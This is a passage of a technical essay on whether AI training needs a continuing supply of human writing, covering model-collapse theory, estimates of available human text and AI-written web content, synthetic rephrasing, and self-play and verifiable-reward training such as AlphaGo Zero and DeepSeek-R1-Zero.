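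Dohmatob and colleagues found that poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, although this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Their theory covers one round of training with a fixed source of synthetic data. It doesn't cover a series in which each improved model generates better data for the next, which would shrink D over time.

The floor also depends on how the developer uses the data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) attributes the floor to mixing human and synthetic examples during training, and shows that training in two separate stages removes it. To do this, the developer must know which examples are synthetic.

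### One data point from outside

In May 2026 *Physical Review Letters* published a version of Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi's preprint *Lost in Retraining* (2025), with a fourth author added. King's College London announced the result in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), saying that as little as one data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases".

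One study examined exponential families, a broad class of probability distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin flip. In each round, the next model trains on M points from the current model and m points from outside, and all of these points are then discarded. Collapse here means that the model can eventually produce only a few kinds of output. This always happens with m = 0 and maximum likelihood, but it may not happen with m = 1, even if M is enormous.

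Even one outside point in a billion can matter, because the random drift it counteracts is also weaker when M is large. A larger M makes each model a more exact copy of the last one, so the variance of the drift per round shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The outside point's pull shrinks in the same proportion, so the balance between the two stays the same.

That balance isn't very accurate, though. For a bell curve with a fixed variance, their formula for the long run gives an expected squared error of about

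s²/(2m).

With one fresh outside point per round, that is s²/2, the same as from averaging two human data points. The accumulating model, with its archive of 100, had 0.016 s². So one data point per round keeps the model from degenerating but leaves its estimate very imprecise.

"One data point" also means one in every round, so a thousand rounds would use a thousand points if each were new. A single stored point may prevent collapse just as well. In one simulation, Jangjoo and colleagues modelled ten arrows that can each point up or down. Without outside data, the model ends up with all ten pointing the same way. When they added an example with two arrows up and eight down, apparently the same one in every round, the model kept its variety over ten million rounds. However, a model that keeps reusing one example settles around that example rather than around the truth.

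Sometimes the loop can do without outside data. A prior, meaning an assumption about which parameter values are plausible before any data comes in, can keep the parameters from running off to an extreme. But for a model of random counts, such as the number of calls per hour, a common choice of prior still let the model collapse to zero, and outside data prevented it. The paper is more careful than the press release, and says that the effect depends on the model, the prior and the outside data. It also says that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. King's College London reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says tests on larger models are still to come.

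### When the generator favours common words

The good results for accumulation depend on the model sampling fairly, so that its errors are equally likely to go in either direction. Real systems often adjust the probabilities before sampling with a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "heron" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and all other words are treated as a single alternative, a temperature of 0.9 cuts it to about 1 in 2,150. The next model is then trained on text in which "heron" is rarer, and the temperature setting cuts its share again.

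Averaging can't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that such a loop degenerates with high probability even if it never deletes any data. The archive stays in the pool but makes up a shrinking share of it. Eventually the model produces either a few outcomes almost exclusively or all outcomes equally often.

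To counter this, they add μ human items for every synthetic one in each round. If θ is the model's list of probabilities, θ₀ the human one and τ(θ) the list after the temperature change, the model moves over time according to

dθ/dt = (τ(θ) − θ) + μ·(θ₀ − θ) + training error.

The first bracket is the push from the model's own sampling, and the second is the pull from human data. Success means the model stays near a point where the two balance.

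They conclude that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, because the earlier work used a poor measure of the distance between a model's output and human text. For example, two texts could draw on a vocabulary of 10,000 words, with one using only the first half and the other only the second, each with equal frequencies. The texts share no words, but the straight-line distance between their frequency lists is only 0.02. The Fisher-Rao distance, which is designed for probabilities, is the largest possible for these texts. A guarantee that a model will stay within a small straight-line distance of human text can therefore be worthless for a large vocabulary.

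Their own guarantee is very demanding. To make the error shrink in proportion to 1/n for n possible outcomes, they suggest a ratio μ of human to synthetic data slightly above n to the power 2.5. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, that would be about ten billion human items per synthetic one, so almost all the data would be human. The theorem shows that this ratio is sufficient but doesn't show that it is necessary, so much less human data might work. The model class is also just a list of outcomes with probabilities, and it lacks the structure that lets a language model learn about one sentence from another.

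### When human data becomes rare

Turgeman and Tirer study the setting closest to that of a developer who collects new web pages every year. After each new batch of data, they refit a Gaussian distribution to everything collected so far. Each batch contains some human and some synthetic points, and nobody can tell which is which. They ask when the fitted model's error goes to zero.

Preventing collapse depends on how much new human data enters the pool. Each round contributes the human share of its new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the whole pool. The error goes to zero if and only if these contributions add up to infinity over all rounds. Any fixed human share is enough, even 1%. If all batches are the same size, a human share that shrinks as 1/ln t, where t is the round number, is also enough, but one that shrinks as 1/√t is not.

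"Goes to zero" can take a very long time. The speed for the estimated mean depends on the synthetic share of each batch:

| Synthetic share of new data | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |
| 100% | it never halves |

With 99% synthetic data, the promise of eventual success has no practical value. In a pool of a million points, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, being able to pick out the human points would make the data roughly a thousand times more useful. With 100% synthetic data, the error stays bounded, and for the mean it is at most twice the error of the first human batch.

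The researchers also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Every mixture with some real images improved on the first model. The loop without new real images never improved on it, though it didn't collapse. But when the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory doesn't predict.

Such results depend on well-behaved models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that under standard assumptions maximum likelihood can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also constructed artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though data accumulates. For practical systems, measurement is probably a better guide than these formulas. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests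 of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, trained on different mixtures of real and synthetic data. With one method of generating data, slightly more than three synthetic items per real one lowered success to 5% below the level for real data alone. Methods whose output drifted faster from the real data reached that point sooner.

### What a filter adds

A verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects outputs, can improve the data if it has information the model lacks.

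Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and a checker passes 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Among the answers that pass, the correct share is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%.

If the next model reproduces that share of correct answers and the checker filters its answers too, the share rises to about 99%. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The improvement comes entirely from the checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If it passed both equally often, the share would stay at 60%, however much data it threw away.

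*SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic data, describes an earlier proof that repeatedly retraining a model on outputs selected by preference optimises human preferences, if the selection is reliable. It also describes earlier experiments in which training on synthetic solutions, including wrong ones, helped models learn to reason more efficiently when labels marked which were correct. These methods need a developer who controls the retraining loop, knows which model wrote the data or has such labels, and a random collection of web pages offers none of this. The proof also concerns a different goal from the accumulation results, because a model that learns from selected outputs moves toward what people like, which may be quite different from what they write.

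A verifier's mistakes can also build up. Suppose 1% of the answers in the example contain an error that the verifier always passes, while it passes correct answers only 90% of the time. The ratio of these erroneous answers to correct ones then grows by about 11% each round, and after 39 rounds the two are equally common. Filtering also can't select what the model never produces, so a fact that has vanished from the output stays lost.

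Some filters work without a verifier. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gezici and Giannotti (2026) fine-tuned language models preferentially on documents to which the models assigned low probability, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Across several datasets and model families, the results were comparable to those from training on human data, and sometimes better. Favouring unusual text counteracts the loss of the tail, but it doesn't check whether the text is true.

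### Archive or new writing?

Premise 3 of the argument needs living people to be the only source that will do. The mathematical results mostly ask for something weaker:

| Result | What it secures | Would a fixed archive do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* | The error stays bounded | Yes, this is what it assumes |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | The model keeps some variety | Apparently, even one reused example |
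| Marchi and colleagues | The model stays near a balance point | Yes, if training keeps drawing on it |
| Turgeman and Tirer | The error goes to zero | Only until it runs out |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | More data keeps helping | Only until it runs out, and only if it still matches the target |

Marchi and colleagues explain in a footnote that their "fresh" human data can be any data from a fixed outside distribution, so random draws from a stored library qualify. The model then moves toward the word frequencies of the library rather than of humanity as a whole, and it can't learn a word that the library lacks.

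Developers may not even need the library. Wu and colleagues studied groups of models that train on each other's output, using linear regression and a wider class of statistical estimators. They found that whether a model collapses depends on where its data ultimately comes from, and that a stable source can be either natural data or an old model that nobody retrains. A developer could therefore keep a good model from 2026 unchanged and use it as a source for later ones. This would limit their errors, though it wouldn't give them what the old model had missed. The developer would also have to exclude any source model that trains only on its own output, because a model that learns from one will collapse even if it also learns from a stable source.

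Xie and Hu report that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. A collapsed model cannot recover without another source of information, but a developer with an archive of human data can delete the model and train a new one.

An endless supply of human data is necessary only if the goal is to remove all error. Any finite archive eventually fails Turgeman and Tirer's condition, since it can't keep adding unused examples forever. However, the loss from no longer adding human data is small for most purposes. In an archive of 15 trillion tokens, the size that *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* gives for the training data of Meta's Llama 3, a phrase that people use once in a billion tokens would appear about 15,000 times. If the occurrences were independent, its measured frequency would typically be within 1% of the true one. A phrase that people use once in 15 trillion tokens would have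 a 37% chance of being absent. More human writing would help with phrases that rare, but they aren't enough to support a strong claim that AI can never do without living people.

These results also assume that the human source never changes. Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data that differs from what the model faces in use. By that definition, old human writing becomes synthetic as language and opinions change, and it creates the same error floor of p²·D, where D now measures how much people have changed. An archive can prevent collapse indefinitely but still be a poor guide to what people will want in 2046.

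## Can synthetic text replace new human text?

An archive of human text can keep models from collapsing, but developers want each model to be better than the last, and for years that has meant training on more text. The size of the archive therefore matters, as does how far synthetic text can extend it.

### How much human text is there?

The best-known estimate comes from the research institute Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024, started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly

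250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their full calculation allows for the uncertainty in each number and gives 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues think that only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on. But a model can train on the same text several times, which they count as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times would give 306 trillion. In their summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

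Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, with an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. Many developers overtrain their models, which means they train a smaller model on more text than the training budget alone would justify, because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward to 2027, and a factor of 100 would have brought it to 2025.

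In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later revised the date because carefully filtered web pages were better training material than they had assumed and repeating text worked well. Better methods could change the date again.

By late 2026 the forecast period has begun, and the public figures are still roughly on trend. Epoch AI's list of training datasets gives 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, 2.4 times as many. At that rate, the largest dataset would reach 300 trillion in autumn 2027. The list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would already be half the stock. But it gives only 23 trillion for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day, so the larger figure may well count something other than distinct text. Some leading developers don't publish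 their dataset sizes.

The flow of new text is small compared with this growth in demand. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Semafor, for *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that the amount of data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year and the amount used for training by 200%. When demand triples every year, a stock that is 7% larger lasts only

ln(1.07) / ln(3) ≈ 0.06 years

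longer, or about three weeks. A whole year of humanity's new web pages would thus postpone the shortage by less than a month.

People also write a great deal that never reaches the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, including social media posts and private messages. They expect this text to be of lower quality, and training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy. Even using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. They calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

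If training datasets keep growing as they have, most of the growth will soon have to come from something other than new human text. In its September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expected that human text might run out before 2030, but that data in general would not if either synthetic data or images, audio and video proved useful enough.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

Humans also write a shrinking share of new web text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that goes back to 2008. It scored each page with Open Pangram, a program that rates text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2.

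Other counts use different definitions. The marketing firm Graphite sampled 55,400 web addresses and counted articles written mostly by AI, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, counted new pages containing any AI text, using a detector that his employer, the software company Ahrefs, was about to release.

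| Source | Pages counted | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | All pages, old and new | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite, in Axios, since early 2025 | New articles, mostly by AI | About half |
| Law, April 2025 | New pages with any AI text | 74% |

These figures are compatible. Law counts a page with one AI-written paragraph, but Graphite does not, and the 10% figure is lower because it includes pages that predate ChatGPT. The shares also vary by type of site. In Common Crawl samples from 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on about 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

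Detectors make mistakes in both directions. If a share p of pages is AI-written, and the detector catches a fraction s of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the human ones, then it flags

s·p + f·(1 − p)

of all pages. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably human, so f is about 0.01. If it caught every AI page, the measured 10% would mean a true share of 9%. If it caught only 70% of them, the true share would be 13%.

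The methodology that Pew Research Center published with the study shows how unreliable the verdict on a single page can be. Open Pangram and a commercial detector from the same company agreed on 96% of pages, but humans wrote most of the pages, so two detectors that flagged pages at random would also agree most of the time. The kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The 35% figure rests on at most 1,500 pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and those pages may be unlike the rest.

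In 2022, the European police agency Europol expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). That forecast was far too high. The AI-generated share measured by Graphite has stayed at around half since early 2025. In Turgeman and Tirer's model of a growing dataset, a synthetic share below half doesn't change how fast the error falls as data accumulates.

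A web full of AI text would make human text harder to find among new pages, but it wouldn't alter snapshots of the web from before 2022. Verified human writing may become more valuable as it becomes scarcer, but that wouldn't make it indispensable.

### How developers make synthetic text

The most common method today is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a human document. For example, it might turn a rambling forum thread about a dripping tap into a short encyclopaedia entry or a set of questions and answers. The rewrite should keep the facts about washers, but it would probably leave out the beginner's wrong word for the valve and the step that confused them. Rephrasing therefore preserves data for skill better than data about people. Rephrasing also shortens the text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web documents averaged 1,243 tokens and their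 Wikipedia-style versions averaged 708. Some of the missing text was surely clutter, but some may have come from the tail.

Developers can also have a model write new material from a seed, such as a keyword or topic. Developers used this method to make Cosmopedia, a public collection of over 39 million synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. For mathematics, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns ordinary pretraining documents into synthetic training data on a large scale.

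When the generator is a stronger model than the one in training, this is a form of distillation. The weaker model, or student, learns to predict the text of the stronger one, or teacher. If the teacher gives each possible next token the probability q and the student gives it p, the student's average loss is

H(q) + KL(q‖p),

where H(q) is the teacher's own uncertainty and KL(q‖p), which is never negative, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The loss is lowest when the two are the same. Plain distillation can therefore bring a small model close to a large one, but it gives the strongest model in the world nobody to learn from. To go beyond the teacher, developers have to add information, either from source documents or by filtering the output. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, gives the example of a model that repairs a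 fault in a program and also writes tests for the repair, which is usually easier. Developers can then discard repairs that fail.

Rephrasing relies much less on the teacher. The data company DatologyAI found in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that simply asking a model to summarise web pages produced training text about as good as Cosmopedia. Rephrasing models with 8 billion parameters were only slightly better than those with 3 billion. Most of the knowledge evidently comes from the documents, and the model mainly makes it easier to learn.

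### Human, synthetic and mixed text compared

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, compared synthetic with human text unusually thoroughly. They trained over 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. To make the synthetic text, they had a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral rephrase web pages and write textbooks on topics taken from keywords. They measured each model's loss on 15 collections of English text that it hadn't seen in training.

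| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
| --- | --- |
| Only rephrased pages | No better |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web text | The same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, for larger datasets |
| Only textbooks | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

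Training only on synthetic text never gave the best results. Kang and colleagues extended their curves to larger models and projected that those trained only on rephrased pages would fall behind those trained on web text. They describe the textbook results as consistent with predictions from collapse theory, but found that rephrased text caused no degradation at the scales they considered. Each model went through only one round of training, so these experiments can't show whether errors would build up over generations.

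Two features of the design affect the size of the differences. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the large speed-up may come from cleaning that an ordinary filter would also have done. But the test collections contained mostly human writing, which favours models trained on a lot of it. A model trained on textbooks might be worse at predicting a chat log but still better at physics.

*BeyondWeb* used 14 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning instead. The mixtures were 60% web text from RedPajama, a lightly filtered public collection, and 40% synthetic text. The average scores, in percent, were:

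| Model size and training tokens | RedPajama only | With Nemotron-Synth | With BeyondWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50.7 | 54.3 | 57.4 |
| 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 53.5 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 56.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 |

Nemotron-Synth also consists of rephrased pages, and is the best part of the synthetic text in Nemotron-CC, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. The 8-billion-parameter model did as well after 23 billion tokens with BeyondWeb's text as it did after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb's text beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens with Cosmopedia as its synthetic part.

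These results come from a company that sells data preparation, and the comparison with RedPajama favors its product because BeyondWeb rephrased a high-quality selection of pages. The lead of two to three points over Nemotron-Synth is fairer evidence. Any benchmark score can also mislead. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* warns that developers who generate data to close benchmark gaps may tailor it to the type and format of the questions, which is one reason some models score well but disappoint in use.

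Researchers disagree about the best mixture. Kang and colleagues found that around 30% was a good share for rephrased text and that larger models tolerated less of it than larger datasets did. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite trend for model size in training runs of a trillion tokens, with the best synthetic share rising from about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model to about 25% for one with 6 billion. But the experiments with the larger model included only 0%, 12.5% and 25%, so the best share could be higher. The same work notes that distillation studies typically find purely synthetic text more efficient, which makes sense if a strong teacher model is available. Whether synthetic text alone is worse therefore depends on the model that generates it.

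The best mixtures in these experiments included human text, but this supports only the modest claim, because RedPajama and the Common Crawl pages were already archives when the researchers downloaded them.

### What developers disclose

The American company Arcee has published the clearest 2026 figures on synthetic text in a large model's training data. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the company's models, including about 6.5 trillion from rephrased web pages and about 1 trillion in languages other than English. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40% of it.

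Such a share would also delay the projected shortage of human text. The projections compare the total size of training datasets with the stock of human text, as if every token were human. If 40% of the tokens are synthetic, a dataset of 300 trillion tokens uses only 180 trillion tokens of human text. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the shortage would come about seven months later than projected.

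There is much less public evidence about the most capable models. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot), Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it, but it gives no percentages. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 only that people widely believe the latest frontier models rely heavily on synthetic data. Arcee calls its own 8 trillion tokens one of the largest publicly documented efforts of this kind, which suggests that other developers have published little. Rephrasing is normal practice, but outsiders can't tell whether a given frontier model's pretraining text is one-tenth synthetic or two-thirds.

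### Human text at one remove

An obvious objection is that an AI trained on synthetic text still depends on humanity indirectly. The models that write synthetic text learned from human text, and rephrased pages started out as human pages. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and chief technology officer of an AI company, made a related point to Axios. He said models are smart because of what people put on the web without them, and asked what would fuel that if people stopped creating knowledge "independent of these models".

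The first part of the objection is right, because without human writing there would have been neither web pages nor a Mistral model to rephrase them. But this shows only that synthetic text depends on existing human writing, not that it needs a continuing supply. If everyone stopped writing tonight, DatologyAI could keep rephrasing the pages it already has, and next year's model could train on the results.

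A better version of the objection relies on the data processing inequality, which implies that a rephrased page can't contain more information about its human source than the original page and the rephrasing model contained together. Synthetic text therefore seems only to dilute the archive.

That would be a serious problem if models already learned everything they could from their training text, but they evidently don't. *BeyondWeb* describes an experiment in which rewriting made-up author biographies improved a model's performance. Models trained on Kang and colleagues' mixture, one-third of which was rephrased pages, reached the same loss with far less training, although no person contributed to the rephrasing. A textbook can likewise teach a student algebra faster than a list of axioms, even though every theorem in it follows from the axioms. The inequality limits how much there is to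 learn, and current training methods seem to be some way from that limit.

However, *BeyondWeb* reports that when web data was limited, training on a model's continuations of existing pages was only slightly better than training on the same pages again. Synthetic text that filled gaps in the web data helped much more. For instance, only 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use chatbots for conversation. Adding conversational text improved the models, but the benefit levelled off quickly.

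Rephrasing can't supply facts that are in neither the archive nor the model, such as who won an election held after the archive closed or whether a new alloy cracks in the cold. Epoch AI raises the same concern about skills, because a language model on its own generates data that reflects what it has already learned, and important abilities may lie outside that. This is the strongest part of Klein's question. But knowledge independent of the models doesn't have to come from human writing. A machine can test the alloy and record the result. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge. They name user messages, sensors and experiments as possible sources, of which only the messages require people.

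### Getting more from the same archive

Developers can also simply train on human text again. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues from 2023, which fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated text is worth. The largest possible gain was between 3 and 15 times the original dataset, and Villalobos and colleagues adopted 5 because the higher values would take a very inefficient number of repetitions. As an illustration, if every pass is worth 80% of the one before, then four passes are worth

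1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 ≈ 2.95

times the original text, and endless passes are worth 5 times. *Continually self-improving AI* suggests combining the two methods. Real text deserves more repetition because it is better, and synthetic text becomes useful when another pass would add little.

Larger models can get more out of a fixed archive too, up to a point. Kang and colleagues describe the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens by the formula

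L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that neither a larger model nor more data removes, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. If D stays the same, a larger N shrinks only the middle term. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with 300 trillion tokens, making models bigger could deliver gains equivalent to about 100 times more computing power under balanced growth. After that, progress from size alone would level off.

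New human writing would lower this limit on the loss only slightly. With β = 0.3, a plausible value for illustration, 7% more text reduces the last term by 2%. The improvement is real, consistent with the modest claim, but tiny for a year of humanity's writing.

Better training methods probably add more to the effective supply of text than new writing does. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year (range 1.3 to 6.3). Part of this comes from learning more from the same data, though nobody knows exactly how much. If the reduction came equally from smaller models and less text, model size and the amount of text needed would each fall by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. An archive of 300 trillion tokens would then be as useful a year later as about 475 trillion tokens are now, while new writing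 equal to 7% of the archive would add 21 trillion.

People learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 20 years would take in 365 million words, or about 460 million tokens. Qwen3's dataset is almost 80,000 times as large. People also learn by seeing and handling things, and they start with brains shaped by evolution, so this doesn't prove that a machine could learn from so little text. But the comparison makes it hard to believe that general skill requires an ever-growing supply of human writing.

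## Can AI learn from checkable tasks and self-play instead of human examples?

Existing text, whether people or models wrote it, mostly teaches a model what people already know. To learn more than that, a system needs another source of information. In the board game Go, a program got one by playing against itself.

### From human games to none

AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had first learned to predict millions of moves by expert players and had then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that was trained without any human games. It started with random moves, and after a few days and about five million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

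AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these numbers to look several moves ahead and usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and the actual result, which improves the next search.

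This works because a program can apply the rules of Go exactly, the rules determine who has won, and millions of practice games require only computing time. Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero something to learn from in its first game, because even a game between two hopeless players has a winner.

The 100–0 score shows that a program can reach superhuman play at Go without any human data, old or new. It isn't a clean test of how much human games help, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with a program called AlphaZero, and a later program, MuZero, learned without being told the rules. A player can win all these games without knowing anything about people, but that isn't true of games in which a machine has to cooperate with people.

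### Rewards from an automatic check

Ordinary language has no rules that settle who has won. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, names this open-endedness as one of the difficulties, along with rewards that come too rarely. But some tasks have something like a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training by trial and reward, lists several, including correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and simulator results. Much of post-training now relies on these verifiable rewards.

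*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest way to train a model on checkable tasks, which uses problems with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place. A program compares that answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write a solution or read the model's.

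Many developers turn these rewards into training with group-relative policy optimisation, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, for example eight.
2. The program gives each solution a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. Each solution gets a score that compares it with the rest of its group: score = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
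4. Training makes the tokens in solutions with positive scores more probable and those in solutions with negative scores less probable, with a limit on how far the model can move in one step.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The same formula, which *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives, produces these scores for other groups:

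| Right answers out of 8 | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect. But if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. By convention, developers then set all the scores to zero, so the model learns nothing from those answers. If the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, all eight answers will be wrong in about 92% of groups (0.99⁸).

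The model therefore needs some competence before this training starts. If it picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would hit a particular three-token answer on average once in 10¹⁵ attempts. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because every game had a winner. In practice, a language model gets its first right answers from pretraining on human text.

### Reasoning without worked examples

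In January 2025, DeepSeek published a test of how much human help a model needs after pretraining. It produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying group-relative policy optimisation to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the required format.

The model's share of correct first answers on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the share to 86.7%. The model's solutions also became longer, and it began rechecking its steps, although it had been given no examples of how to do this.

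But its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. The reward depended on the answer, so training did little to make the reasoning readable. The company first trained DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for people to use, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. In this case, automatic checking was enough to improve the model's skill, but the model still learned from examples how to write the way people expect.

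R1-Zero also relied on problems whose answers people already knew and on a very large body of pretraining text, both of which are part of the stock. An archive could have supplied anything its training took from the flow, so R1-Zero is evidence against premise 3, at least for contest mathematics.

### Systems that write their own problems

A developer can run out of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and the obvious next step is to let the model write more.

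In the 2025 paper *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming puzzles it set for itself instead of human examples. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python can check the answers to all three kinds of puzzle. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so hard but solvable puzzles earn the highest reward.

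This training started with a 7-billion-parameter code model from Alibaba and a single trivial program. It raised the model's average score on coding and mathematics tests by 10.2 percentage points, to 50.4%. The mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points, even though all the puzzles were about code. The model did slightly better than comparable ones trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

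*R-Zero*, a paper by Chengsong Huang and colleagues from the same year, does not use Python. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. This improved a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores by about 6.5 points. But as the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

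A vote can only work if mistakes are more scattered than right answers. If three attempts in ten are right and four in ten make the same sign error, the wrong answer wins the vote, and training then makes that error more common.

Bo Liu and colleagues at Meta tried a third approach in *SPICE*, also from 2025. The question writer draws a question and its answer from a document, and the solver has to answer without seeing that document. Average scores rose by 8.9 points in mathematics and 9.8 in general reasoning. The model may lack some of the information in the documents, but that information can come from existing documents in an archive.

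Calling this kind of training "zero data", as several papers do, is misleading. It requires no new problems written by people, but people made other parts of it:

| System | What decides whether an answer is right | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | The rules and the learning method |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Known answers and tests | Pretraining text, problems and answers |
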